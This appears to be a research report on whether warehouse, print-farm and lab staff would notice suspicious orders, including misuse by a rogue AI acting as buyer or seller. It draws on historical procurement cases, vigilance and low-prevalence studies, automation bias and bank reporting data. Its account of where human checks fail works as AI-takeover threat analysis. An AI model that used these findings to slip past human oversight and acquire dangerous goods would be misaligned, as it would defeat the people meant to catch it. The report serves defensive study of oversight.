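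Workers who stop for a closer look also risk missing their targets. A packer with a target of 250 boxes an hour falls four boxes behind by puzzling over an order for one minute. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that after three to five minutes without activity, they had to explain themselves to a manager. Amazon later gave the committee a more lenient definition, under which "time off task" starts to count after an hour of unexplained idleness in a shift. Workers may also find the pressure hard to judge. A British worker quoted by Fairwork (2025) had to meet a target without really knowing how Amazon calculated it.

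The pace also makes the warehouse's records an unreliable count of how often workers looked at items. One worker who had ten copies of a book told Cheon and Erickson that he scanned one copy ten times and then shelved them all. The log would show ten scans, though he may have looked at only one book.

Other warehouses may be slower. *At the Mercy of the Market* (Kowalski, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of warehouse workers to compare conditions at Amazon and Walmart. According to the news report *Cornell study finds fast online delivery demands worsening warehouse job conditions* (2026), the surveys covered more than 1,400 workers at Amazon and about 450 at Walmart, and work intensity was worse at Amazon. Amazon's figures should therefore not be applied to a small fulfillment service that packs a few hundred parcels a day.

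### Orders that give the machines trouble

Both kinds of business send problem cases to a person. In a print farm, these are the files that software cannot repair and the prints that fail. Markforged's *Behind the Scenes* reported that the printer maker's own 25-machine farm produced 10,500 sample parts in one month with a yield of about 92 percent, so roughly one part in 12 was unusable. The technician in *Beneath the Layers* saw at least one failure a week at MakeXYZ, and about one a month on the industrial machines at a later job. These figures are not directly comparable, because Markforged counted parts and the technician probably counted print jobs.

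Amazon employs workers called Problem Solvers, who handle items that others cannot process, for instance because something is wrong with the item itself. In most warehouses, staff would also deal with crushed parcels and addresses that the carrier's software rejects.

These workers have a better chance than most of noticing something odd. They can stop an order, and they often have to find out what it was supposed to contain. But orders reach them because of ordinary faults, such as a part that came loose from the printer or has a wall that is too thin, or a parcel that somebody dropped. If dangerous parts fail as often as harmless ones, technicians at a farm with Markforged's yield would take an extra look at 8 percent of the dangerous ones, and they would spend it working out why the print had failed.

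Workers in these jobs can also face pressure to work fast. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees thought Amazon's tracking gave people too little credit for handling problem items they could not complete, and that Amazon should reward them for it. Under a system like that, even a worker whose job is to investigate strange items has a reason to clear them in the quickest way.

### Unfamiliar shapes and familiar goods

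A print technician may have minutes to look at an object, compared with a warehouse picker's seconds, but often has more trouble recognizing it. The picker handles catalog products with names and barcodes, while a printed part may have a shape that nobody outside the customer's office has seen. The low-cost farms in the trade article make toy dragons, orthotics, electronics housings and defense parts, so an unfamiliar shape is no reason for alarm.

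Each item in a warehouse is usually unremarkable, so anything suspicious would lie in the combination of items or in the buyer. The packer is the first person on the floor who could see the combination. A rogue AI could use a fulfillment service as a seller whose goods the service stores or as a buyer who receives them. Pickers don't normally deal with sellers or buyers, and questions about a new seller would fall to the staff who open accounts, who work away from the shelves.

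At a small business, one person sees more of this. A small resin-printing shop advertised on Workopolis for a single operator to prepare files, run the printers and inspect the parts. If that operator also answers the customer's emails, as the MakeXYZ technician did, they have a fair chance of noticing when what the customer writes is inconsistent with what comes out of the printer. At a large service, the emails and the printed part may reach two people who never speak to each other.

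## Cases in which workers noticed, and cases in which they did not

Four cases between 1988 and 2011 show how staff have dealt with orders that turned out to be alarming. All the buyers were human, and the suppliers were a microbial culture collection, a chemical company, two steel forges and a machine shop. Their work was fairly similar to that of the newer services, because people took the orders, made or fetched the goods, and shipped them. In two cases, staff raised the alarm and police or FBI agents acted on it. In another, a company reported its concerns to the British government, which did very little. In the last, the staff apparently suspected nothing.

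### Three vials of plague bacteria

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing laboratory in Ohio, ordered three vials of the bacterium that causes bubonic plague from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, Harris presented himself as a qualified microbiologist and falsely claimed to own a laboratory. His employer's spokesman said he was certified only to test drinking water. The collection filled the $300 order.

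Harris then telephoned to ask about his shipment. The operator became suspicious, and the collection alerted the authorities. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, a reprinted Washington Post report, reports that several workers grew suspicious after Harris "pestered" them. In all the accounts, a conversation raised the alarm, but none records which of his remarks seemed wrong.

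Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, his testimony to Congress as head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, described a consultation with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before the matter went to the police. Officers later found the vials in the glove compartment of Harris's car. Crenson and Mendoza (2002), two Associated Press reporters, wrote that agents arrived the day after the bacteria did, and that Harris might have succeeded if he had not called. The suspicion was correct, but it arose after the vials had left the building.

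Before that call, the false claim about the laboratory had been accepted. Harris had also told colleagues at work that he was a white supremacist, but they presumably didn't know about the order, and the collection's staff, who did, didn't know his views.

It is less certain that the operator prevented an attack. The bacteria had lost much of their potency. Harris claimed to be researching a book on defense against biological warfare, and a Harvard terrorism expert who knew of him told Crenson and Mendoza that she thought he was harmless. The staff did catch a customer who had lied about his credentials to get a dangerous organism, and one would want them to catch that whatever he meant to do with it.

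Prosecutors then discovered that no federal law prohibited a private person from possessing plague bacteria, so they charged Harris with wire fraud for the false statements in his order. He received 18 months' probation. *Bioterrorism*, an official history by the Federal Select Agent Program, credits the case with prompting Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Rules under that law took effect in April 1997 and required laboratories to register certain organisms with the CDC when shipping and receiving them. An international federation also urged the world's 450 culture collections to track disease agents voluntarily. Possession was still legal when Burnham testified in 1999, and general rules on it came only in 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001. These changes made routine some of the screening that the operator had done by chance.

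### A parcel at a freight terminal

In January 2011, Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered phenol through the website of Carolina Biological Supply, a company in North Carolina. Phenol is a toxic chemical that college chemistry classes use routinely, but it can also be an ingredient in an explosive. Aldawsari wanted the trucking company Con-way Freight to hold the parcel for him at a Lubbock terminal.

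According to the FBI's complaint, as summarized in FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*, staff at the terminal were the first to become suspicious, after Aldawsari telephoned on January 30 to say that a package was coming and ask them to keep it until he could collect it. The company told the Lubbock police, who told the FBI. The US Department of Justice's press release *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon*, which is based on the FBI affidavit, adds that the freight company returned the order to the supplier.

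Carolina Biological reported the order to the FBI on February 1. Its chief executive, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011), said the company realized the order was suspicious one day after shipping it, and recalled it. He did not explain how the company realized this. If Con-way's staff or the police had contacted the company, both reports came from the same initial suspicion. Emptywheel's *FBI Gets Its Lone Wolf, Just in Time for PATRIOT Debate* (2011), a legal commentator's reading of the affidavit, found it unclear whether the FBI office in North Carolina had heard of the order independently. Until it is clear whether the two reports were independent, it would be wrong to count this as two workers at two companies catching the same man.

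At an FBI agent's request, an employee of the supplier then telephoned Aldawsari on February 3 and asked what the phenol was for. He falsely claimed a link to a university and described the work as "off-campus, personal research." Five days later the agent called, posing as another employee, and Aldawsari described a project to make cleaning products smell better. He grew frustrated with the questions and canceled the order. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison for Attempted Use of Weapon* (2012) reports that he then placed an order with another company. FBI agents searched his apartment twice in February and found other chemicals, equipment and a journal about plans for an attack. They arrested him on February 23. A jury convicted him in June 2012, the judge sentenced him to life in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2014.

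Aldawsari had bought two other ingredients in December 2010, and neither seller reported him, according to a Time article quoted by Emptywheel. Con-way itself had carried one of those orders, which he collected at the company's terminal. Most of his other supplies came straight to his apartment, Orr reported in *Texas bomb plot* for CBS News, and there was no sign that the authorities had known about him before the two companies called. By then he had spent several months acquiring nearly all the chemicals he needed, according to Davis (2014) in the appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Khalid Aldawsari*.

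#### Was it the telephone call or the training?

In a statement printed by Truckinginfo, a trade magazine, Con-way instead credited "training and experience" and security protocols that its local managers had applied to the shipment. The company had worked for several years with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security on an escalation plan, which sets out whom employees should tell about a suspicion. Michigan Public, a radio network in the company's home state, also described a program that trained employees to spot suspicious shipments.

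Inbound Logistics' *Truckers Play Role in Homeland Security*, an interview with the company, gives the most detail. A dock supervisor noticed the label because phenol does not often go to residential addresses. He told his own supervisor, who looked at the shipment and paperwork and contacted the regional security manager. An Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) gives a similar explanation, that the order did not appear to be for commercial use.

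The complaint deserves more weight because the FBI wrote it for a court soon after the events, whereas Con-way had a reason to advertise its training. The dates also support it. If the supplier shipped the phenol one day before it called the FBI, the parcel left North Carolina on January 31, the day after Aldawsari's call, so nobody in Lubbock could have read the label when he called. The simplest reconstruction is that the call made the staff wary, the label then gave them a specific reason to object, and they used the escalation plan to decide where to report it.

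The training account also does not easily explain the December parcel. Con-way's arrangements with the FBI were already several years old, yet a hazardous chemical for the same student still went through. Perhaps different people were on shift, or the paperwork looked more ordinary, but the program did not catch every shipment of this kind.

Training probably helped Con-way's staff more with reporting their suspicion than with noticing that something was wrong. A dock worker who feels vaguely uneasy and has no instructions must decide whether to bother the police, while Con-way's supervisor only had to tell the next person on a list. Because the terminal staff had been trained, the case is partly evidence for planned checks.

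### Steel tubes for Iraq

In 1988 two English steel companies, Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters, were handling orders for large steel tubes for Iraq. Walter Somers's inquiry came from the Space Research Corporation, gun designer Gerald Bull's company. The tubes were supposedly for a petrochemical project but were in fact parts of an enormous gun, later known as the supergun.

Walter Somers had doubts early on. A Security Service note from July 1988 describes a firm, evidently Walter Somers, that reported the buyer's approach to defense intelligence. The firm was suspicious partly because the buyer had not explained who the customer was or what the tubes were for. Sir Richard Scott, a judge who investigated British exports to Iraq, reproduced the note in his report, and The Independent published extracts from the report in *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996). Dr Rex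 Bayliss of Walter Somers and the local member of Parliament, Sir Hal Miller, also took the company's concerns to the trade and defense ministries. A minister later told Parliament that there had been three approaches on the company's behalf (Hansard, 1990).

According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), a metallurgist at the Ministry of Defence spoke to the company by telephone on June 16 and 22. He concluded that the tubes were almost certainly pressure vessels of unclear function, and he gave no advice. In the Security Service note, a Ministry of Defence scientist lists gun barrels among the likely uses. If the note is accurate, someone in government had the right answer within weeks and did not pass it to the people who could have stopped the export. The trade ministry decided that the tubes did not need an export license.

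Walter Somers also reported that it had been approached about aiming equipment. According to another minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the ministry replied that it would not license such an export, but took no further action because it saw no connection with any other order. Scott found that nobody saw the connection because trade officials had made no written record of what Miller and Bayliss told them, so their colleagues in export licensing could not link the Walter Somers order with the one at Forgemasters. He judged that this "went further than mere muddle."

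Customs officers seized tubes at an English port in April 1990, nearly two years after the first warnings. Both companies came under criminal investigation, but prosecutors withdrew the charges that November. A company that had reported its own order had still come under suspicion, which could discourage others from reporting theirs.

Other people handled the tubes without raising the alarm. Greek authorities detained Paul Ashwell, a British truck driver carrying one consignment, and charged him with importing a gun. *Middle East*, a cable from the US Embassy in London that month, reports a British minister's statement that the government did not believe he had knowingly committed an offense. Ashwell had spent more time with the cargo than any official in London, but he was in a poor position to know what it was.

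### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

The roughly 30 permanent staff at Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory near Kuala Lumpur, apparently didn't know that the parts they machined were for uranium centrifuges. The parts were for Libya, and the order came through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who supplied other countries' nuclear programs. The fullest account is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004).

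A Dubai businessman named Tahir placed the order, worth about 13 million ringgit. The staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir also sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, who worked at the factory as a technical consultant from April 2002 to October 2003. Tinner always took back his drawings when a component was finished. The staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets, and according to the police, "No suspicions were aroused."

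The factory sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. On October 4, 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto found five containers of parts on a ship bound for Libya, packed in wooden boxes that still carried the factory's logo. The quantities in the police list add up to 25,442 parts. American and British intelligence officers told the Malaysian police about the matter that November, so the people who had made the parts played no role in the discovery.

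Malaysian police had reason to go easy on the factory, which belonged to the prime minister's son, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The claim that the staff knew nothing therefore needs other support, and the best is technical, though it also comes from Malaysian agencies. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the country's atomic licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The licensing board wrote that no one could assign them a definite use without knowing a significant portion of the whole assembly. A machinist who had been told the parts were for oil and gas was therefore very unlikely to recognize them.

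This is the print-farm inspector's problem on a larger scale.

### Which condition failed

The cases divide into six episodes when compared with the four conditions for stopping an order, because some staff missed something that others at the same company later caught.

| Episode | Saw a sign | Found it odd | Reported it | Somebody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's original order | Perhaps | No | No | – |
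| Harris's telephone call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after delivery |
| Aldawsari's purchases in December | Unclear | Apparently not | No | – |
| Aldawsari's phenol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before he could collect it |
| Walter Somers's tubes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| The Malaysian factory | Yes, in the consultant's habits | No | No | – |

Recognition was the step that failed most often. In three of the six episodes, the order went through because nobody, as far as anyone knows, thought it strange. The British case failed at the last step, even though the company had gone to two ministries and recruited a member of Parliament. A packer who mentions a doubt to a shift supervisor would have much less backing than that.

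This column of the table provides almost no evidence about how often suspicious workers speak up. Everyone recorded as suspicious did speak up, but suspicions that workers keep to themselves seldom leave a record. Someone at one of the December sellers may have wondered about the order and let it go.

### The customer or the object

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that an object itself aroused suspicion. Harris aroused suspicion by what he said on the telephone, and according to the FBI, so did Aldawsari. Walter Somers was uneasy about a buyer who left out the most basic facts. Nobody has explained what alerted Carolina Biological.

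The evidence is less clear-cut than that suggests. Con-way's account begins with a label on a parcel. According to the embassy cable, Miller said the British companies had doubts because the tubes' specifications did not match their stated use. The cable also notes that he wanted to protect a local employer from prosecution. A request for aiming equipment is almost odd in itself. But the label and the specifications were strange only in relation to a destination or a stated purpose, and phenol on its way to a college would have attracted no attention. In the terms used for the cloud labs and print farms, the customers were anomalous much more than the orders were.

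One reason is that the suppliers sold these goods routinely. The American Type Culture Collection sold microbes, so a request for one was no surprise, and a forge that makes heavy steel tubes expects orders for them. Staff in such places get used to objects that would startle an outsider. They also know, perhaps without putting it into words, how their usual customers behave.

The Malaysian case limits this conclusion. The customer's own representative was in the building for a year and a half, and the staff saw him behave secretively, yet they accepted an innocent explanation. Contact with a customer gives workers something to judge, but they may still judge it wrongly, and long acquaintance may even make them less suspicious.

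The pattern may also reflect which cases get recorded. A clerk may refuse an order because the item itself is plainly odd, and if the police are not involved, there is little record of the refusal. The items ordered may therefore raise more suspicion than the published cases suggest.

If the pattern is real, it matters which human jobs a service keeps. The MakeXYZ technician who could chat with customers was in a similar position to the operator who took Harris's call. An Emerald operator loading a tube, or an Amazon picker at a robot station, is more like the truck driver in Greece.

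### Why the cases give no rate

The Harris and Aldawsari cases are not enough to show that staff are good at noticing dangerous customers. The prosecutor in Texas said after the sentencing that Aldawsari "may well have gone undetected" without observant private citizens. She was probably right, but her remark is about one man who was caught. To know how often staff notice, we would also need to count the people who ordered something for a bad purpose and were not noticed, and most of those are unknown.

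The public record can mislead badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people place 1,000 malicious orders and staff notice 5 percent of them. Of the noticed orders, 90 percent become public through an arrest and a press release. Of the missed ones, only 2 percent do, because somebody is hurt or an intelligence service finds out. The public record then contains 45 successes and 19 failures, which suggests a success rate of 70 percent, 14 times the true figure. If staff noticed half of the orders instead, the record would contain 450 successes and 10 failures, or 98 percent, and a handful of cases would be too few to show which of the two rates was the true one.

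We know about Harris and Aldawsari because staff reported them, so those cases were bound to include a worker who noticed. The other two became public through customs officers and intelligence services, after the goods had left the factory. Two cases of each kind are far too few for a comparison, but staff did worse as a check in the two cases that were discovered without them. The sales to Aldawsari that staff missed in December 2010 are on record only because his later phenol order was caught. If that order had gone through too, the earlier sales would have stayed unknown unless he carried out an attack.

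False alarms are missing too, because an innocent student whose parcel a freight company returns does not usually make the news. Harris's 1998 arrest is an exception, though the mistake was the FBI's and not a worker's. The Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) reports that agents arrested him in Las Vegas over what they took for deadly anthrax, which proved to be a harmless vaccine. Without a count of such mistakes, nobody can say whether the telephone operator in Maryland had unusually good judgment or worked among people who were suspicious of many callers and were right about one. Finding out would take a test in which somebody knows beforehand which orders are bad and counts how many the staff catch.

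## Experiments and field measurements of how often people notice

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how often people notice a target, and US officials have run similar tests at airports. The subjects were mostly volunteers, radiologists and baggage screeners who knew roughly what they were supposed to find. Packers and cloud lab operators haven't been told what to look for, so the results need some adjustment before they can be applied to them.

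### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research. To imitate the job, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours and respond on the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in the second, after which the rate hardly changed.

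Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not keep up their attention for so long without mistakes, so laziness does not explain the decline. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, reproduces curves from three laboratories that show the same fall. People also respond more slowly as a session goes on, though an interruption helps.

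The signals in those three laboratories came about 30 times an hour, but a warehouse worker could pack boxes for years without handling a dangerous order. Packing also keeps the hands and eyes busy, unlike watching a clock. That might help a worker stay alert, or it might use up the attention needed to notice an odd order, and we can't tell which from Mackworth's experiment.

### Rare targets

Mackworth's signal lasted a moment. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the person examining it moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and an item on a packing bench also stays put. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people miss rare things even under these easier conditions. Their volunteers looked for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and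 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

This low-prevalence effect has held up well in later experiments. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which cites both of those figures, lists experiments that found it in searches for letters, driving hazards, mammogram abnormalities and skin lesions. Miss rates can be higher than those Wolfe found. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts them at 40 percent or more in some studies of untrained people, with targets in a tenth of the pictures or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews studies showing that professionals are also susceptible, including radiologists, airport officers and drivers.

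Laboratory experiments seldom test targets much rarer than 1 percent, because a volunteer would have to look at thousands of pictures to see a handful of them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied rarer targets using records from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game whose players inspect bags for banned items. Across millions of bags, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. It would be unwise to extend this trend to an order that turns up once in a million, because the line must reach zero somewhere. But nothing in the data suggests that detection improves when targets become rarer still.

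The players had no security training and nothing at stake, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to staff at these services. The direction of the result is what matters here, because misuse by a rogue AI would be far rarer than the game's rarest items.

#### Why people miss them

One explanation is that searchers start to want more evidence before they say yes. After hundreds of bags without a weapon, they are more likely to take an ambiguous shape for another hairdryer. Psychologists call this a shift in criterion and distinguish it from losing the ability to tell a weapon from a hairdryer. Another explanation is haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a habit of answering "nothing there" faster and faster, until the searcher sometimes answers before looking properly. Attention can also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily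 missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10 percent and 50 percent of trials among 60 members of the public and, as their title indicates, attributed most misses at low prevalence to mind wandering.

A shift in criterion may be less of a problem in a warehouse than in the laboratory, because it seems to depend on feedback. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found that rarity made people more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target when they were told whether each answer was right, but more willing to do so when they were told nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a later meta-analysis of the experiments on such shifts. Packers normally don't learn whether an order they let through was harmful. A packer who has seen nothing odd for months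 might therefore be quicker to judge an order odd, provided they are judging orders at all. Haste and wandering attention would still affect them as much as a laboratory volunteer.

Attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people work together on the same search. The only change that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and this also raised false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards help somewhat, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger influence.

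The failure of the paired search is relevant to the idea that an order is safer when several people handle it. Two people who search together may each rely on the other, or stop at the same moment. Some hospitals have a second reader examine each mammogram, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did no better than this. People who handle an order at different stations are more like the two readers than the searching pair, but neither the unloader nor the packer is looking for anything.

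### When software has already checked

A print technician normally receives a file only after software has approved it, and a packer's scanner confirms that each item belongs in the box. A machine's approval affects how carefully people look. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on two related errors. In complacency, a person fails to monitor an automated system properly because it has been reliable. In automation bias, a person follows a computer's advice in place of their own judgment, and so misses a problem the computer did not flag or acts on a wrong warning.

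Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Work at a packing station generally fits this description. The two researchers also found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

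In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues looked at the first failure after a system had worked correctly many times, and separated wrong advice from missing advice. A service worker would usually face missing advice, because the software wasn't designed to look for misuse and so raises no alarm. The worker may still take the lack of an alarm to mean that the order is fine. That may be how the two-sugar plate got through in the GPT-5 trial.

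### Covert tests at airports

In undercover tests in the United States, Homeland Security testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Airport screeners have a clear duty, regular training and time to look at each bag, all of which might help them notice much more than a packer would. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 2015 ABC News report on these tests, by Fishel and colleagues, for miss rates as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 percent among radiologists.

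Inattention alone is unlikely to explain a miss rate as high as 95 percent. The department's inspector general, John Roth, ran covert tests of his own and told Congress in November 2015 that he had found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. Officials keep the detailed results secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 67 failures involved a screener who looked at an item and passed it. The testers also knew how checkpoints work, so they may have gotten through more often than an ordinary traveler with a forgotten knife would.

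The figure therefore measures how well a whole checkpoint works more than how well one person notices things. It is a useful warning about services too, because the equipment, procedures and staff can all fail on the same item even where a government pays people to look for a danger. A company that has never tested its packers doesn't know how well they would do.

### Bank tellers against the computer

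Banks offer the closest thing to a field measurement of how often ordinary staff notice strange customers. US law requires banks to file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of more than $5,000 involves illegal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. Cases reach a bank's compliance staff mainly through alerts from software that monitors accounts for departures from their usual pattern, or through staff referrals. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, visited banks and asked how each route performed.

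One bank gave figures for the whole of 2009, which appear in FinCEN's *Report on Outreach to Depository Institutions with Assets under $5 Billion*.

| Where the case began | Cases investigated | Reports filed | Share that led to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 167 | 35 | 21% |
| Automated system | 272 | 4 | 1.5% |
| All | 439 | 39 | 9% |

At one bank, a teller's suspicion was about 14 times as likely as a computer alert to end in a report, but this was an extreme case. Another bank told FinCEN that staff referrals led to only about 20 percent of the reports it filed, and most banks believed that the split between referrals and alerts was closer to equal. The banks did agree that a given referral was more likely than a given alert to lead to a report.

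Large banks had the same impression. FinCEN's *Report on Outreach to Large Depository Institutions* (2009) covers visits to eight of them, and all eight considered staff referrals their most productive source. At one, staff started 25 percent of the investigations, but those investigations led to 45 percent of the money-laundering reports the bank eventually filed. By that measure, an investigation started by an employee was roughly two and a half times as likely to produce a report as one that began elsewhere.

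The banks said this was because their employees meet customers. They can see a customer's demeanor or hear him say that he does not want the bank to file a report on his cash. At one bank with a stable staff and clientele, tellers knew what transactions should look like. At another, a borrower began to deposit cash that smelled strongly of pepper, which a transaction record would not show. Drug smugglers sometimes use pepper to confuse sniffer dogs.

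These numbers are weaker evidence of how often people notice than they first appear. They measure how often a suspicion seemed worth reporting, and nobody knows how many launderers the tellers served without suspecting anything. A report is also the bank's judgment, not proof of a crime. The compliance officer usually knows who raised the case, and may find a colleague's story about a nervous customer more persuasive than a line in a printout. The computer's poor score also depends partly on the bank's thresholds, since stricter ones would produce fewer and better alerts. Data on how well automated monitoring performs are hard to collect, according to a paper from Swift, the bank messaging network.

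Tellers also have more help than packers, because banks train them and tell them where to report suspicions. At one bank with ten branches, staff sent in about 20 internal reports a month, and about four of those became official reports. Most of the four concerned structuring, in which a customer splits up cash transactions to avoid a reporting rule. Structuring is a familiar offense that training covers. The tellers' record is therefore partly evidence about people looking for a known offense by a customer they know, and only partly about a general sense that something is wrong.

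### What makes a worker speak up

Workers' suspicions can only act as a check if they tell someone. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, for instance as a troublemaker. The sample is small, and the concerns were about matters such as a colleague's performance or a company's policy. A warehouse worker with a doubt about a parcel would have much less evidence, and wrongly suspecting a customer is also embarrassing.

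Doubt about whose job it is to report a problem can keep people from reporting it, even when the sign is obvious. Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three students who did not know about the experiment sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Each student apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Only 10 percent of students reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who deliberately ignored it.

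This experiment suggests that counting the people who handle an order may overstate how well it is checked. An inspector who finds a part strange knows that an engineer accepted the file and a technician printed the part, and may reasonably conclude that they saw no problem. The effect might be weaker among staff at separate stations, who do not watch one another's faces as the students did, but they can still tell that earlier staff let the order through.

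Time pressure has a similar effect on people who would otherwise help. Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, and placed a man who seemed to be in distress on their route. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. Helping a stranger differs from reporting one, but the students were under much less time pressure than a packer who has 37 seconds to pack a whole box.

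Job insecurity may also discourage people from speaking up. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed workers in the United States and Italy and found that those who feared for their jobs left more of their accidents unreported. The survey cannot prove that insecurity caused the under-reporting, and workers have a personal reason to hide an accident that doesn't apply to a strange order. Still, the finding makes it more plausible that Emerald's temporary operators would hesitate to question an order.

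Banks have removed some of these obstacles. Large ones give branch staff a form or a toll-free number, and the law protects banks and their employees from liability for a report. But feedback is still a problem. At one smaller bank, employees never hear whether their referral led to a report. Another bank complained that it never learned what became of the reports it filed, and that some of its managers undervalued the work as a result. The bank with the peppery cash spent nearly 160 hours on the case and filed seven reports before the Drug Enforcement Administration contacted it. Few print farms would probably keep reporting for that long without a response.

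### Training and the duty to report

Training helps people who look for a defined set of things. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that several studies have found screeners need initial and regular computer-based practice to read X-ray images well. International rules now require this practice.

The evidence is weaker for training meant to make people generally alert. One of the smaller banks told FinCEN that referrals rose immediately after its annual course, when the rules were fresh in employees' minds. This suggests that training works but wears off, although the bank gave no numbers and did not say whether the extra referrals were useful. Another bank thought its tellers were making too few referrals and planned more training. Neither bank had a comparison group.

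The US Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that it had found no good evidence that the method worked. It drew on reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people who judged from behavior whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Clerks who deal with customers may do better because they can compare what a customer says with what the customer orders, whereas the officers usually had only a passenger's face and manner to judge.

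A legal duty is another way to get workers to report. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, on chemicals that can be misused to make explosives, requires businesses and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours. Grounds for suspicion include a buyer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use and a quantity that is unusual for legitimate use. Sellers must have procedures for detecting such transactions and must instruct their sales staff in the rules. Governments must organize regular training and awareness campaigns. On paper, a shop assistant has nearly everything that the packer lacks: a defined list of chemicals to watch, a duty to report and a national contact point to call.

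It is hard to tell how well this works. An earlier regulation, in force since 2013, had already introduced a duty to report. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) records that member states saw an increase in reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts, but gives no total. The increase could mean that staff noticed more, that they reported what they had always noticed, or that the law had made them nervous. People continued to misuse the chemicals, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) for the present law listed insufficient awareness along the supply chain among the causes. Many of these substances are also found at lower concentrations in ordinary goods such as disinfectants and nail polish remover, so cashiers see innocent versions every day.

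The stricter law has no published evaluation yet either. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), the Commission adopted a monitoring program in June 2020 and was still carrying out its evaluation in November 2025. The page gives no count of reports. It names attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all after the first duty to report took effect in September 2014. Those attacks show that the duty did not stop everyone, but they don't show how many attempts it stopped, for the same reason that the famous cases of alert staff don't show how often staff notice.

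A count would need careful reading in any case. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* reports that the Dutch financial intelligence unit received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions that year, a sharp increase on the year before, while the number of transactions it went on to declare suspicious fell. When a law punishes businesses for failing to report but not for false alarms, they have a reason to report anything doubtful, and somebody still has to find the few reports that matter.

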